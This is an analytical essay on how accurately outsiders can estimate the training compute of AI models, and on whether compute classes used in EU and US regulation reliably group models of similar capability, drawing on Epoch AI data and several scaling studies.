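The 85% figure is more questionable, because it is far above the range that Erben and colleagues report. It may measure how much of the time the chips were busy, which can be high even when they do much less arithmetic than they could. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which could mean either the share of time busy or the share of possible arithmetic done. An operation count would help settle this, but the Thomson report's section on training compute states the formula for one without giving a result.

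The Thomson total also leaves out the compute used to train the Qwen model. The Commission says that when a developer builds on existing weights, the compute that produced them counts toward the cumulative total. If Qwen's developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount in two of the Commission's examples, this would add about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the reported figure. The Qwen model has 17 billion active parameters, so its pre-training would have needed more than 90 trillion tokens to take Thomson over 10^25 FLOP. Chen and colleagues are therefore probably right that Thomson is below the systemic-risk threshold, even if their figure is several times too low under the Commission's rule.

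Utilisation can also be much lower than the usual assumption. Beam's developers reached 21% during steady pre-training and averaged 18% when the slow periods after restarts were included. An outsider who assumed 30% to 50% would overestimate Beam's compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. The same assumption would underestimate the compute of Thomson's main stage if its 85% utilisation figure is accurate.

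When developers disclose enough to use both methods, the results are reasonably close. Erben and colleagues compared the two for 23 models in Epoch AI's data and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). When the figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean differs from each by a factor of about 1.18. Averaging won't correct an error that affects both methods, such as a training phase omitted from both, but a large gap between the figures would give a regulator reason to look more closely.

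### What insiders and outsiders can achieve

The European Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and to report a compute estimate whose error, in their best judgement, is at most 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and still be within this tolerance. Hardware-based estimates and operation counts differ by more than 30% on average, so a provider may need to investigate why its two figures disagree.

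The tolerance is reasonable for a company that has records of its own chips, training time and data. Outsiders do much worse. Epoch AI assigns each of its estimates to one of three grades, which correspond to 90% confidence intervals:

- A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value. This covers cases where the developer reported everything, or where only the utilisation is missing.
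- A "likely" estimate should be within a factor of 10, for example because the number format is also unknown.
- A "speculative" estimate should be within a factor of 31. It relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported quantities such as hardware and training time.

These factors apply in both directions, so the interval for a "confident" estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP runs from 10^25 to 9 × 10^25, nearly a whole compute class. The interval for a "likely" estimate covers two classes, and the interval for a "speculative" one covers about three.

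The grades are coarse and will often overstate the error in compute. Epoch AI gives each model one grade, based on whichever of its compute, parameter count and data set size is least certain. Even a figure that the developer reported directly is graded as uncertain by a factor of 3, although Epoch AI says such figures leave little room for error. The figures for open models such as Llama 3.1 are therefore much more accurate than their grade implies. Closed models, whose developers don't release the weights or many details, tend to have the worst estimates.

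Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4 is speculative and relies on secondhand reports about the model's hardware and training time. Erben and colleagues cite one report that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. They also say that training a leading model usually takes two to four months. On those figures, 60 days at 20% utilisation gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 120 days at 60% gives about 4.9 × 10^25. Most combinations are above the EU threshold, but the lowest and highest estimates would still differ by a factor of six even if the chip count were confirmed.

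An analyst can apply the hardware method indirectly by dividing a model's training cost by the hourly price of a chip to find the chip-time. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and recorded 3.4 × 10^25. That range covers almost all of the class from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

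Epoch AI had even less information about Claude Opus 4. Based on the likely scale of an earlier, smaller Claude model, it estimated that training Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure it recorded, 1.5 × 10^26, would put the model above the American states' threshold, but half of the range on a logarithmic scale is below that threshold.

Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based on known details of its predecessor, Grok 3, and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up its training. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 30% to 50% utilisation, this would be 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI gives a total of about 5 × 10^26, which would require 57% utilisation, or perhaps faster 8-bit arithmetic for some of the work. All these figures are between 10^26 and 10^27, so Grok 4's compute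 class is more certain than its exact compute, if the chip-hours are about right.

According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That ratio alone is not enough to calculate how much total training compute grew, even if pre-training compute was the same for both models. If reinforcement learning for Grok 3 used 1% as much compute as pre-training, the tenfold increase would raise the total by about 9%. If it used 10%, the total would rise by about 82%.

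There seems to be no comparable published estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, even though it estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing roughly fivefold a year. This is probably because developers have disclosed less, and Epoch AI can count only models whose compute it can estimate. The absence of known models above 5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore poor evidence that none exist.

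Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates could help set an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, but they don't show how much went into any one model, because a company divides its capacity among many projects. When other details are scarce, Epoch AI can also infer training compute from benchmark scores, but the resulting figure then depends on the capability that an analyst may want to compare it with.

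### How often an estimate puts a model in the wrong class

A model with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, like the invented model Birch, appears to belong to the class from 10^25 to 10^26. We can calculate the chance that it does by assuming that the error is log-normal, meaning that the estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If the 90% interval extends a factor of 3 in either direction, the standard deviation is log10(3)/1.645, or 0.29 powers of ten. The class's upper boundary is 0.30 powers of ten above the estimate, about one standard deviation, while the lower boundary is 0.70 below it.

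| Grade of the estimate | True value below 10^25 | Between 10^25 and 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 1% | 84% | 15% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 13% | 56% | 31% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 22% | 41% | 37% |

With a speculative estimate, a model is more likely to be outside its apparent class than inside it. Even if the estimate is in the middle of the class, at about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance of a correct classification is only 42%, compared with 59% for a likely estimate and 92% for a confident one. Classification is less reliable close to a boundary, even with a confident estimate. If Cedar's 8 × 10^25 FLOP were a confident outside estimate, there would be about a 37% chance that its true compute was above 10^26 FLOP.

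Comparing more models raises the risk that at least one is in the wrong class. If three models each have a "confident" estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and their errors are independent, the chance that all three belong to the class is about 60%. That chance falls to 18% if the estimates are "likely" and 7% if they are "speculative".

These probabilities are based only on the estimate, and other evidence can refine them. Fewer models exist at higher levels of compute, so the chance that a model's true compute is above 10^26 FLOP may be somewhat lower than the table shows. A developer's statement can also rule out part of the range, as when Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

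The consequences of an error depend on how the estimate is used. If a regulator filtered models at 10^25 FLOP, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 would wrongly include the model 1%, 13% or 22% of the time, depending on how uncertain the estimate is, and lead to some unnecessary tests. At the American threshold of 10^26, the same estimate would wrongly exclude the model 15%, 31% or 37% of the time. An analyst who uses the compute class as a reference group has to consider errors in both directions for every model in the group.

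### Error within a class

Even if every model is in the right class, errors in the estimates can hide the relation between compute and capability. If models are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the standard deviation of their true compute is 1/√12, or 0.29 powers of ten. The error in a confident estimate has the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of the error is about twice as large for a likely estimate (0.61) and about three times as large for a speculative one (0.91).

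An analyst who plots benchmark scores against these estimates will see a trend that is too flat. Some models will appear too far to the right and others too far to the left, so the same difference in scores is stretched over a wider range of apparent compute. When the errors are random and unrelated to true compute, the expected slope is:

observed slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of true compute and E is the variance of the error. With confident estimates, the observed slope is about 50% of the true one. It falls to 18% with likely estimates and 9% with speculative ones. If tenfold more compute really raised a score by 10 points, the analyst would expect to find increases of about 5, 2 and 1 points respectively. The analyst might conclude that compute hardly matters within the class, when the estimates are simply too poor to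 show its effect.

Some errors are systematic rather than random. If an analyst assumes 30% utilisation for every model and the true rate is 45%, every estimate will be a third too low. The slope will be correct, but the whole group will be placed too low relative to a legal threshold. Real data probably contain both kinds of error.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows which models belong to the class. In practice, the analyst sorts models by estimated compute, so some from neighbouring classes are included. If the database covers a wide range of compute, the slope is distorted less than in the calculation above, but true compute varies more within the class. For models spread evenly across a class, the standard deviation of true compute is a factor of 1.9. When the analyst selects by estimate, it rises to about 2.6 with confident estimates, 4.7 with likely ones and 8.9 with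 speculative ones.

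## Can benchmark scores stand in for missing compute figures?

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, an analyst can still impute its training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to reach the same scores. Epoch AI used this method for some entries in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, including OpenAI's GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25). An imputed figure gives a rough idea of a model's scale, but it can't support a compute-class comparison, because the comparison is meant to test whether models with similar compute have similar abilities, and imputation assumes that they do.

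### Reading compute off a curve

Epoch AI begins with models that have both known training compute and published scores. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then steeply, and flattens out as scores approach the maximum. The simplest version is:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here S is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model gets half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. To impute a model's compute, the analyst puts in its score and solves for x:

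x = m + ln(S / (1 − S)) / k

Suppose the invented models Alder (2 × 10^25 FLOP, 71%) and Birch (5 × 10^25 FLOP, 75%) both lie on the curve. Then k is about 0.51, m is about 23.55, and the imputed compute for a third model that scores 73% is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median, which limits the influence of any one unusual score. It also considers other evidence, such as the developer's computing resources. Methods improve over time, so a recent model usually needs less compute than an older one to reach the same score. For this reason, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It judged that the models with undisclosed compute were probably more efficient than Llama 3, but outsiders can't check this without the compute figures they are trying to estimate.

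To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the fit, singly or as a family, and then imputed their compute.

| Model left out of the fit | True compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
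| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 405B, with its family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The seven imputed figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Two of them moved a model from below 10^25 FLOP to above it. Removing the smaller models in its family from the fit also raised the estimate for the 405B model from 2.6 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of reference models affects the estimate even for a well-documented model.

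All these test cases are models whose developers disclosed enough to calculate compute directly, but the method is meant for models without such disclosures. If the developers of those models train them unusually efficiently, the errors will be larger, and most will be overestimates of compute.

Small differences in score also correspond to large differences in compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI finds that scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 3-point difference in score corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in compute, and many individual scores have a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

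Epoch AI doesn't impute compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because these models use extra inference compute to reach their scores. It also didn't impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models. Better methods had probably raised that model's scores, so imputation would have overstated its compute. Leading developers now mostly release reasoning models, so imputation can supply few of the missing compute figures for top models.

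According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on many tasks, such as coding and search. An analyst who estimated compute from scores on those tasks would rank the two models in the wrong order.

### A use that doesn't depend on capability

Imputation is more defensible when the question is about compute alone. Epoch AI imputed figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a study of how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere. It then fitted trends to the language models among the ten largest training runs at each date, and found that compute grew about 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold elsewhere.

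Leaving out the 11 models would have created gaps in the record of recent large training runs. A twofold error is also small when compute grows 4.8-fold a year, or more than a hundredfold in three years. Epoch AI reports that the imputed figures did not noticeably change its main results, but it kept them out of the underlying dataset because they were more speculative than most of the other estimates.

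Imputation could introduce bias even here. If newer models need less training compute than the reference models to reach the same benchmark score, imputation overstates their compute and makes compute growth look faster than it was.

### How imputation hides an outlier

Suppose a developer trains another invented model, Elm, with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as those behind Alder and Birch. With ordinary methods, Elm would score 62% on the curve above. Instead it scores 73%, the same as an ordinary model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The analyst therefore imputes 3 × 10^25 FLOP and puts Elm in the next class up, where it looks ordinary because its score is between Alder's 71% and Birch's 75%.

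In its true class, Elm would be 11 points above the curve. The mistake distorts both classes by removing the model that shows what 3 × 10^24 FLOP can achieve from the lower one and adding another model that fits the trend to the upper one. A regulator might conclude that models below 10^25 FLOP are too weak to need testing, when Elm is evidence that they aren't.

This happens with any difference in efficiency. If e is a model's efficiency relative to the reference models, then on a single benchmark, ignoring noise:

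imputed compute = true compute × e

The result is an estimate of effective compute. The model then can't score above or below the curve, because the analyst chose its compute to put it there. With several benchmarks, some scores will still miss their curves, but only because the model is better at some tests than at others. Its overall efficiency is already included in the compute figure. This method underestimates the training compute of inefficient models. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, using methods a tenth as efficient as usual, would get an imputed figure of 3 × 10^25 and would appear to be below the American threshold.

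Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude imputed figures when analyzing how benchmarks relate to compute, and the database records the estimation method in a field so that users can filter them out. People can easily lose this information when they copy the figures elsewhere. The list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels both the imputed figure for GPT-4o and the hardware-based figure for GPT-4 "low-precision".

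An imputed compute figure could still be a reason to test a model, since high effective compute suggests high ability. But the benchmark scores the analyst already has show ability more directly.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely depending on their source. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, apparently based on benchmark scores. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% to 50% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, this would be between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* takes its figures for large undisclosed models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, some 60 times the figure in Epoch AI's list. The lowest and highest figures are two classes apart, and most of the hardware-based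 range is in the class between them.

The choice of compute figure can also change how efficient a model appears. "Secret Sauce" finds GPT-4.5 less efficient, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. Using 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5 would roughly cancel that difference if the study's slope and everything else stayed the same.

Estimating compute from something other than a model's ability could avoid the circularity. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tries to infer a closed model's parameter count from the text it has memorised. It warns that an absolute estimate may be impossible or imprecise, and also considers comparing the sizes of two models. Even an exact parameter count would leave a model's compute class uncertain, because the amount of training text would still be unknown. A dense model with 100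 billion parameters takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10^25 on 40 trillion.

### Which models are missing

An analyst who rejects imputed figures can leave out every model that has no better estimate. Epoch AI's charts of GPQA Diamond and mathematics scores against compute exclude many of the top performers, including o1, for this reason. The missing models are probably far from a random sample, so leaving them out probably biases the comparison as well as making it less precise.

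The most detailed evidence comes from *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of public records up to 12 August 2026. Costa checked which of 62 selected AI systems had a training-compute estimate and which had a time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on long tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

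| Costa's selected systems | Number | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

In Costa's sample, only seven systems have both a compute figure and a METR horizon, and those seven were released close together. The open systems have compute figures but no horizons, and 19 closed systems with horizons lack compute figures. No closed system released in 2026 has a compute estimate.

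The audit is a preprint by a single author. Costa chose the systems partly because they had the records the planned analysis needed, and describes them as a sample rather than a census, so 19 of 27 isn't an estimate of the share of closed models across the industry that lack compute figures. The pattern of missing figures is more informative than the percentages. Costa argues that disclosure depends on how a developer releases its models, its general practice and the date, so the gaps are "unlikely to be ignorable".

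For a safety threshold, the danger is that the missing models include the most capable ones. Suppose a class contains ten models, and the threshold for stronger safeguards is again 20 of 40 hacking exercises. The six models with disclosed compute solve between 5 and 9 exercises, while the four without it solve 12, 15, 18 and 22. An analyst who drops those four will report that the class reaches 9 at most, and will miss the one model above the threshold. If four models had been missing at random, the analyst would have had a 60% chance of including that model. Here the chance is zero because its compute is undisclosed, and adding more disclosed models of the same kind wouldn't help.

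The error can make a new model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. If the analyst uses the class as a filter, the missing models make the class look safer than it is. If the analyst uses the class as a reference group, a new model that solves 15 exercises will look extraordinary beside the six models with disclosed compute, although three existing models solve at least as many. The first error is worse for safety because it could leave a dangerous model untested.

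It can be hard to tell even which way missing compute figures bias a published result. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Its main result uses only models with "confident" or "likely" compute estimates. The author concedes that this excludes o1, which may have reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute. Leaving o1 out made progress at that level look faster, but a commenter expected such omissions usually to make progress look slower.

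An informal 2025 post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared METR's task-length horizons with Epoch AI's compute figures. It found that the horizon grew about fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute, but only 3.2-fold for the four GPT models alone. The analysis lacked compute data for several leading models, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

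Repeating an analysis without the doubtful figures is a useful check, but it can be too easy to pass. The "Secret Sauce" study removed the 16 models with LifeArchitect.ai figures from its 809 and found the same general patterns. Removing so few models can hardly change an average over 809, though it could easily change the highest score in a class.

### What an analyst can say with bounds

An analyst can include a model with undisclosed compute in the comparison by estimating a range for its compute, as long as the estimate doesn't rely on the model's benchmark scores. In its spending study, Epoch AI gave 10th-to-90th-percentile ranges of 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Each range fits within one class, although there is a 20% chance that the true value is outside it. The range for Sora Turbo, a video model, is 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, which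 covers two classes.

The analyst can then check whether a conclusion holds across each model's range of possible compute. To test the claim that no known model below 10^25 FLOP solves 20 or more hacking exercises, the analyst would list every model that might be below that figure, including those that are probably above it. If all of them solve fewer than 20, the claim holds even if their exact compute is unknown. If one solves 22 and its range runs from 5 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the claim is unproven, and the regulator would need either a better compute figure or a lower filter threshold.

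This approach needs test results for every model on the list, but it doesn't need a point estimate of compute for any of them. Closed models may be easier to include than their secrecy suggests, since all 19 of Costa's systems without a compute estimate have a METR horizon. The open systems in the sample have compute estimates but no METR horizon, so somebody would have to test them.

When compute estimates have wide ranges, it can be unclear which models exceed a threshold. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were probably below that level but that it couldn't confidently rule out. Even if all 33 are above the threshold, the true number could be anywhere from 33 to 55.

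Developers could narrow these ranges without revealing a model's design. Costa recommends disclosing compute with uncertainty bounds, and Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to report compute consistently so that others can tell how much progress comes from scale and how much from new algorithms. Reporting that a model took between 2 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, for example, would place it in a single class without disclosing its parameter count or training data.

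## How much do models trained with similar compute differ in capability?

The within-class spread, or the variation in capability among models trained with similar compute, is wide on general benchmarks. Even after accounting for developer and release date, some models use training compute dozens of times more efficiently than others. If every developer disclosed its training compute, analysts could put each model in the right class, but their comparisons would still depend on this spread.

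### Expressing the spread in units of compute

An analyst can separate the effect of compute from everything else by splitting a model's score into two parts:

score = f(log C) + r

C is training compute, f is the trend across many models, and r is the residual, the part of the score that compute doesn't explain. A residual of 11 benchmark points is hard to compare with the width of a class, which is a range of FLOP. To translate it, the analyst first converts each score S to log-odds, ln(S / (1 − S)). This turns the S-shaped curve used for imputation into a straight line with slope b, the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. The residual, also in log-odds, then corresponds to a compute factor:

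M = 10^(r/b)

An ordinary model would need M times as much compute to match a given model's score. If M is 10, the given model performs like an ordinary one a class higher. For example, the invented model Elm scored 73% where the curve predicted 62%, a residual of about 0.51 in log-odds. The curve also rises by about 0.51 for each tenfold increase in compute, so Elm's M is about 10.

The factor depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.79, Elm's extra 11 points would correspond to only 4.4 times the compute. Random errors in compute estimates make the spread look wider than it is, because they flatten the slope and enlarge the residuals.

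In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson applied this conversion to 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, they found a slope of 0.79. They also estimated a separate efficiency level for each major developer and each of three release periods, so a model's residual is its departure from the prediction for its developer and period. Among ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap was 186-fold. These gaps span about 1.6 and 2.3 compute classes, respectively.

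If the residuals follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how often the model trained with less compute would score higher. The table assumes both models come from the same developer and period.

| Ratio of training compute | Chance that the model with less compute scores higher, MMLU-Pro | Same chance, MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 41% |
| 4 | 25% | 32% |
| 10 | 13% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 6% |

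Cedar has four times Alder's compute. At that ratio, Alder would still have a one-in-four chance of scoring higher on MMLU-Pro. Compute is a good predictor of which of two models is more capable when they are two classes apart, but a poor one when they are in the same class.

Differences between developers add to this spread. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, while the most efficient major developer used its compute about 61 times as efficiently, a gap of more than 25-fold between large companies. Some of these estimates are very uncertain, especially those for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

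Errors in the compute figures probably inflate the spread. The data set lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is consistent with counting all 671 billion of its parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, so the figure is probably about 18 times too high, which makes the model look less efficient than it is. Other mixture-of-experts models may have the same problem. But the 41-fold gap would fit inside a single class only if these errors had inflated it by a factor of four.

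Training compute predicts capability better across a wide range of compute than within a single class. It explains 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro performance across all 809 models and 45% among those from the major developers. But a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, while compute within a class varies by at most a factor of ten. If models are spread evenly across a class and vary as much as the 41-fold gap implies, compute would explain only about 17% of the differences among models from one developer and period.

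Mertens and colleagues also find that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which would be a strong argument for compute thresholds if it held. But the finding relies on a compute estimate for GPT-4.5 that is some 60 times the one in Epoch AI's list. When they leave out such estimates, the best model is DeepSeek-V3, and compute still seems to explain most of its lead over Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period (1.5 of about 1.8 in log-odds). If only DeepSeek-V3's active parameters were counted and the slope stayed the same, compute would contribute about 0.5. The frontier result therefore depends on doubtful compute figures for one or two models.

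### Why compute works better within a family

Compute is a much better guide to capability within a model family, a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains with much the same recipe. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a way to compare families. They collected the scores of 77 base models (pre-trained but not post-trained) from 21 families on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

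They then used principal component analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The line explained more than 90% of the variation (an R² above 0.9):

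capability = θ × log C + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ from family to family. Two families can therefore have quite different capabilities at the same compute, even if each follows its own line closely.

Ruan and colleagues made predictions across model families by replacing compute with the capability components. This let them include models such as GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not disclosed. They predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require it to act as an agent, using simple benchmarks and models weaker than GPT-3.5. Their method can compare rival developers' models because it measures some of each model's abilities directly.

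The fit within families is less impressive than an R² of 0.9 suggests, because many open families have only three to five sizes and a straight line will fit three or four steadily rising points quite well. Still, later work also found it useful to give each family its own level. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple formula with compute and a separate intercept for each family predicted benchmark scores slightly better than the paper's own, more elaborate method.

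For safety, this favours comparing a new model with tested models from the same family rather than with competing models trained with similar compute, provided that the models in the family were trained using the same methods.

### How high the best models in a class reach

For a filter, the important quantity is how capable the best models are at a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues) estimates this as a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed.

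Most of their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face ran standard benchmarks on thousands of open models until March 2025. The main analysis covers six of these benchmarks. Most of the models are post-trained variants of a much smaller number of base models, and the researchers assigned each variant the compute of its base model. The boundary therefore shows the performance people achieved with a given amount of pre-training and the post-training methods of the time.

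The researchers fitted the boundary as a sigmoid:

q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y0 is the lowest level of the boundary, and L is the most it can rise above that level. The constants a and β determine where the rise happens and how steep it is. To place the curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would, the researchers penalised it about 49 times as heavily for each point it fell below a model's score as for each point it rose above one.

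They chose a high percentile instead of the best score because the best score depends on how many models people have made. Even with the same methods, the best of a thousand variants of one base model will usually score higher than the best of ten, just by chance. A single model trained on the test questions could also determine the best score for its class.

The table gives the fitted boundary at 10^24 FLOP and the result of testing each boundary on later models.

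| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Fit for later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less stable |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70% | Within 2 percentage points |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Boundary kept rising |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Within 2 percentage points |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | Within 2 percentage points |
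| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 56% | Within 2 percentage points |

To test this on later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to one period and checked it on the next, over the range of compute that both periods covered. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many models from the second period exceeded the boundary fitted to the first.

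This is the best evidence that compute can support a filter, but the test was fairly easy. Each new period lasted only three months, while a legal threshold may stay the same for years. The share of models below a boundary can't exceed 100%, so the error on the cautious side can't exceed two percentage points, and only the limit on error in the other direction is very useful for judging the method. The larger errors were mostly at medium to high compute, the part of the range that matters most for safety.

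Zhang and colleagues also compared the sigmoid with simpler boundaries. One used the same ceiling for every model, regardless of compute. Another divided the models into bands of compute and gave each band a flat ceiling. This resembles a compute-class comparison, except that the bands held similar numbers of models and did not each span a factor of ten. When tested on later models, the single ceiling missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 percentage points, the banded version by 2.8 and the sigmoid by 2.2. The bands therefore gave a little over half of the sigmoid's improvement over the single ceiling, so reducing a model's known compute to a class loses some accuracy.

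The leaderboard was incomplete, so the researchers tested about 2,400 more open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Some belonged to families that the leaderboard lacked, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The best new scores were still generally below the old boundaries, and the main exceptions were on MATH Level 5. That boundary had risen mostly among models with high compute, with little sign of a general improvement among smaller ones.

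This check covers about a year after the leaderboard closed, so it is more demanding than the quarter-to-quarter test. But it mostly covers small models. The researchers chose mainly the models with the most likes on Hugging Face, and the largest base model named in their list of common families has 34 billion parameters. The result therefore provides little evidence about models that might cross a legal threshold.

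### Base models out of order

Base models often score lower than others pre-trained with less compute. The best scores of post-trained models rise much more consistently with compute. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than its performance straight after pre-training. The difference is greatest on tasks where post-training helps most. Base models were already close to the best post-trained scores for their compute on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on MATH Level 5 and IFEval.

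Part of this contrast comes from comparing single models with large groups. A base model contributes one score, whereas the boundary can draw on hundreds of variants, so chance affects the boundary less. The leaderboard data included 633 models built on Llama 3 8B alone. Observed scores near the top mostly rose with compute, which is evidence that the boundary does too. The fitted sigmoid adds no evidence of this, because its formula never allows the boundary to fall as compute rises.

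For safety, ranking models by their potential after post-training is more useful than ranking their base models, particularly when anyone can download a model and post-train it. If Birch scores poorly on hacking exercises before post-training, a regulator shouldn't take that as a sign that it is weaker than Alder. But the same finding counts against the reference-group argument, because knowing what the best variants at a given compute can do doesn't tell the analyst whether a particular variant is one of them.

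Zhang and colleagues also looked at principal components of the six benchmark scores. The first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the boundary for the first clearly rose with compute, while the boundaries for the other two were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues found that the second and third components also generally followed compute within a family. The two results are compatible because one developer's larger models may become steadily better at, say, programming relative to other skills, while differences between developers hide any such pattern in the full set of models.

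The first component in such an analysis usually reflects a model's general level, and the others reflect its profile, such as being better at mathematics than its general level would suggest. On this reading, an analyst can infer something about a model's general level from its compute, but very little about its profile. If Cedar's developer had specialised it for security work, an analyst could not tell from its compute.

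### The models above the boundary

A 0.98 boundary is meant to leave 2% of models above it. If its coverage is two percentage points too low, 4% of models exceed it. This is a small calibration error on a benchmark, but for a safety threshold it doubles the number of models that a developer or regulator would wrongly expect to stay below the boundary.

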